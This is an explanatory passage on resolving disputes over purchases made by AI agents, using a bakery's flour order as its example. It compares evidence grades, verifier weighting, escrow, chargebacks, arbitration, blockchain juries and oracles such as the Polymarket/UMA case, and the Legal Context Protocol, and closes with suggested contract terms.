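| SELF | The acting agent's own report | The mill's agent reports 16 sacks delivered |
| SIGN | A statement with the acting agent's signature | The same report, signed |
| WIT | A signed statement from an outsider who was present | The driver signs for 14 sacks |
| REC | A signed receipt from an outside system with no stake in the result | An independent haulier's scanner records 14 sacks |
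| ATT | A statement from protected hardware | A tamper-resistant scale signs the weight |
| PROOF | A mathematical proof of correctness | Not available for flour, but possible for a calculation |

Each grade outranks the ones above it in the table, except that neither WIT nor REC outranks the other, because a witness confirms having seen something while a receipt shows that a system processed it.

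Before the deal, the parties sign a statement of the task that includes a floor, the lowest grade they will accept. Afterwards, several verifiers, which can be simple programs, AI judges or people, each give a verdict and list the evidence they relied on. A single item below the floor disqualifies the whole verdict. In the standard version, each verifier's weight is

weightᵢ = Wᵢ if all its evidence meets the floor, and 0 otherwise,

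where Wᵢ reflects how reliable verifier i has been in the past. The side with more weight wins. With a floor of REC, the dispute over the sacks might look like this:

| Verifier | Evidence it used | Verdict | Reliability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt checker | Haulier's scan | Two sacks short | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First AI judge | Report by the mill's agent | Complete | 0.8 | 0 |
| Second AI judge | Haulier's scan and the report | Complete | 0.7 | 0 |

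Without a floor, the mill would win by 1.5 to 0.9. With it, the bakery wins by 0.9 to 0.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan want the rule to stop weak items from adding up to a strong grade, but it also gives verifiers a reason to ignore corroboration. A verifier that relies on both the driver's statement and the haulier's scan gets the grade SIGN, the highest grade that both items reach. If the floor is REC, its verdict then does not count, although the scan alone would have been enough. RAILS allows extra grades, so the parties could fix this by adding one for "any independent evidence" between SIGN and the WIT–REC pair and using it as their floor.

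A settlement stays provisional, and so reversible, until it meets four conditions:

- the evidence reaches the floor,
- the verifiers' combined confidence is high enough,
- no conflict between them remains open,
- the time for appeals has run out.

An appeal sends the case back to the verifiers with any new evidence. If they can't reach the required confidence, a human arbiter joins them, but that verdict must meet the same requirement. RAILS also requires stronger safeguards for riskier deals. A small, routine order would get one automatic check and settle immediately, while the riskiest deals need a human arbiter and a deposit that covers the full amount.

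The system's central guarantee is that no significant payment is based on evidence below the agreed floor. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that this follows from the definitions. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the verdict is right, that the haulier's scanner worked, or that the parties chose a sensible floor. It also depends on verifiers honestly listing what they used.

A high floor can leave a dispute undecided. If the haulier kept no record and nothing else reaches REC, RAILS eventually closes the dispute as "unverifiable" and issues no instruction about the money. Whoever holds the €320 at that point has the advantage, so the parties need their own rule for that outcome.

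### Escrow, arbitrators and token holders

Banks and verifiers aren't the only possible judges. The options differ most in how much they cost relative to a small order.

| Forum | Typical speed | Cost | Appeal | Record it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card chargeback | Weeks to months | Usually free for the customer, a fee for the merchant | A further round, then the card company | Documents from both sides, chiefly the merchant's |
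| Escrow with a delivery check | Immediate once the check succeeds | A service fee | None, unless the contract adds one | A haulier's scan or another agreed signal |
| Arbitration | Months, less on documents alone | Hundreds to thousands of euros | Courts step in only for serious faults, such as bias | Whatever the parties submit |
| Blockchain jury | Days to weeks | Jurors' fees, which rise with each appeal | A larger jury | Files that the parties upload |
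| Blockchain oracle | Hours if nobody objects, days if somebody does | A deposit, which the loser forfeits | Usually none after the final vote | Public information and the wording of the question |

In escrow, a third party holds the payment until an agreed event occurs. This suits agents because software can check the event and release the money. But a haulier's scan shows only that sacks arrived, not that they contained bread flour. The escrow service could therefore wait 24 hours after the scan and release the €320 only if the bakery hasn't objected. If the bakery objects, someone still has to decide the dispute.

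A card payment can work like escrow for a short time. Stripe's *Handle orders from agents* explains that Stripe normally takes the money right after an agent's purchase but lets the seller choose to collect it later. The bank usually reserves the amount for about a week, which would cover delivery on Friday.

Arbitration is better for questions that sensor data can't settle, such as whether flour promised "by Friday" had to leave the mill or reach the bakery by then. Courts in most countries will also enforce the award. But the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large US provider, has in recent years charged businesses more than $900 to file a claim, plus the arbitrator's fee, which makes no sense for a dispute over €32 of flour.

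AI may reduce the cost of resolving disputes. Since November 2025 the AAA has offered an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no hearing. The AI analyses the documents and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before signing. Kotecha, in *Agentic Dispute Protocol*, proposes a common data format so that agents could file claims and exchange evidence automatically. The protocol's goal, which has not been demonstrated, is to resolve disputes in days instead of months.

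With a blockchain jury, strangers decide the dispute instead of an arbitrator. On Kleros, the best-known example, people deposit tokens for a chance to serve as jurors. The system picks jurors from among them at random, and those who vote with the majority receive tokens from those who don't. Each appeal roughly doubles the jury, for example from three to seven and then to 15.

Larger juries help only if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. If jurors vote independently and each is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of seven 97%. But if a convincing fake screenshot cuts each juror's chance of being right to 40%, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of seven only 29%. An appeal to a larger jury would then make a wrong verdict more likely. The payment rule also rewards jurors for predicting the other votes, and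 the true answer is usually, but not always, the best prediction.

### A mineral deal that nobody had signed

A blockchain oracle is a service that supplies programs on a blockchain with information about outside events. Prediction markets need one to pay the winners, and a dispute from March 2025 shows how it can fail.

Users of the prediction market Polymarket traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with US President Donald Trump before April. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so nobody disputed who had bet what, at which price or when. Polymarket relied on an oracle called UMA to decide the outcome. Anyone could put down a deposit and propose an answer, which others could challenge. If the challenges continued, holders of UMA's token voted.

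On 25 March, UMA settled the market as "Yes". The two governments had negotiated terms in February but didn't sign an agreement until 30 April. According to reports at the time, one large holder had cast about a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket accepted that the result contradicted its own clarification of the question, but didn't consider this a market failure and refused refunds.

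Suppose an AI agent had forecast "no deal before April" and could prove it with a valid signature, a trusted timestamp and a receipt from a transparency log. The market would still have paid the other side, and a forecasting benchmark that took its answers from Polymarket would have marked the agent wrong.

The bakery's forecast could lead to a similar dispute on a smaller scale, because "The bakery will need 400 kg" could mean the flour it used or the flour it would have used if the oven hadn't broken on Wednesday. If the software firm's fee depends on accuracy, the contract should name the measure, such as kilograms used according to weekly stock counts, and the person who decides how to treat events like the broken oven. That person shouldn't have a financial stake in the decision. UMA's system couldn't guarantee this because token holders could also bet on Polymarket.

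### The Legal Context Protocol

Whatever rules the parties choose, they need to be able to prove later which ones they chose. The Legal Context Protocol (LCP), an open standard from June 2026, addresses this. The AAA and a company called Integra Ledger look after it, and founding contributors include Google and IBM. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, a purchase works as follows:

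1. The agent retrieves the terms for the transaction.
2. It hashes them and compares the result with the hash the seller has quoted.
3. If they match and the agent accepts the terms, it pays, and the hash becomes part of the payment record.
4. Each side keeps a copy of the terms.

Sellers can adopt much less than this. A draft of the specification, Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, requires only a small file at a fixed place on the seller's website, with a link to the terms. Everything else belongs to optional levels:

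| Level | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A link to the terms | Which version applied on the day |
| 2 | A hash of the terms, tied to the transaction | Whether the buyer explicitly agreed |
| 3 | The buyer's signature on that hash | Whether the agent had authority to sign |
| 4 | The forum, the governing law and contacts for complaints | Whether a court will enforce those choices |

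Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* warns that at level 1 the party that kept better records, usually the larger one, has the advantage. It also notes that no binding authority has settled whether an agent that buys under such terms commits its principal. Consumer protection law can override the terms at any level.

The signature at level 3 can also mislead. If an agent shows the baker a summary and signs the full document, the signature is valid even though she never saw the text it covers. To prevent this, the Legal Context Protocol draft requires the document she sees to match the signed one byte for byte. As with mandates, though, she may still approve the text without reading it.

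Accounts of the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) differ on whether it can stop a purchase. PYMNTS reports that it halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, while the AAA describes it as an audit trail that never blocks a deal. The pause probably comes from a separate policy that the buyer gives its agent. One sample policy in the LCP draft requires human approval above $10,000, so a €320 order would not need it.

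The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) makes an agreement provable but not enforceable. Its *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* adds that the protocol doesn't solve model mistakes or questions of authority. The AAA earns fees from arbitration, so it stands to gain if agents' contracts routinely name a forum, but the standard doesn't require anyone to choose the AAA. The LCP's *Level 4* lists mediation, escrow and checks before payment as alternatives. It recommends these checks for large numbers of small transactions, where a dispute afterwards would cost more than it could recover.

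### What to agree before the first order

The bakery and the mill can settle most of these matters in one page of terms that covers all their orders. The draft LCP has fields for the forum, the governing law and a hash of the exact dispute clause, so each order could point to that page.

| Term | A workable rule for the flour orders |
|---|---|
| Forum | The marketplace's dispute staff decide claims up to €1,000 on documents; an arbitrator decides larger ones |
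| Priority of records | The latest terms both sides signed, then the fallbacks agreed for reconciling their logs; for arrival, the haulier's scan |
| Burden of proof | Each side proves the facts that its own systems record |
| Preservation | Both keep the signed messages, the terms and the agents' instructions for six months, or longer after a complaint |
| Cancellation | Either side may cancel within two hours through the marketplace |

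The terms should send any claim about the marketplace's own software, however small, to an outsider. They should also deal with chargebacks, which the mill can't exclude. If the bakery recovers €32 from its bank and the marketplace then rules for the mill, the bakery should have to pay the money back.

The rule on burden of proof matters most when records are missing. Under it, the mill has to prove it sent 16 sacks, and the bakery has to prove what it told its agent to buy. If one side fails to produce a record it promised to keep, the judge may assume the record would have helped the other side. Arbitrators often draw this inference anyway, but writing it down gives both firms a reason to keep their logs. This inference should apply only to records on the agreed list, so that neither firm loses for failing to save something neither expected to need.

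Six months is longer than the roughly 120 days card networks usually allow to start a chargeback. It is also longer than some AI providers keep their records, so the software firm has to save its own copy of the baker's instruction.

A cancellation period protects both sides from mistakes that a person would spot at a glance, such as an order for 4,000 kg of flour. It works best if the seller collects payment only after the period ends, so that a cancelled order needs no refund. But it also lets either side back out without penalty if the price moves. For flour, that risk is very small over two hours. For assets whose prices move quickly, limiting the size of each order would be a better safeguard.
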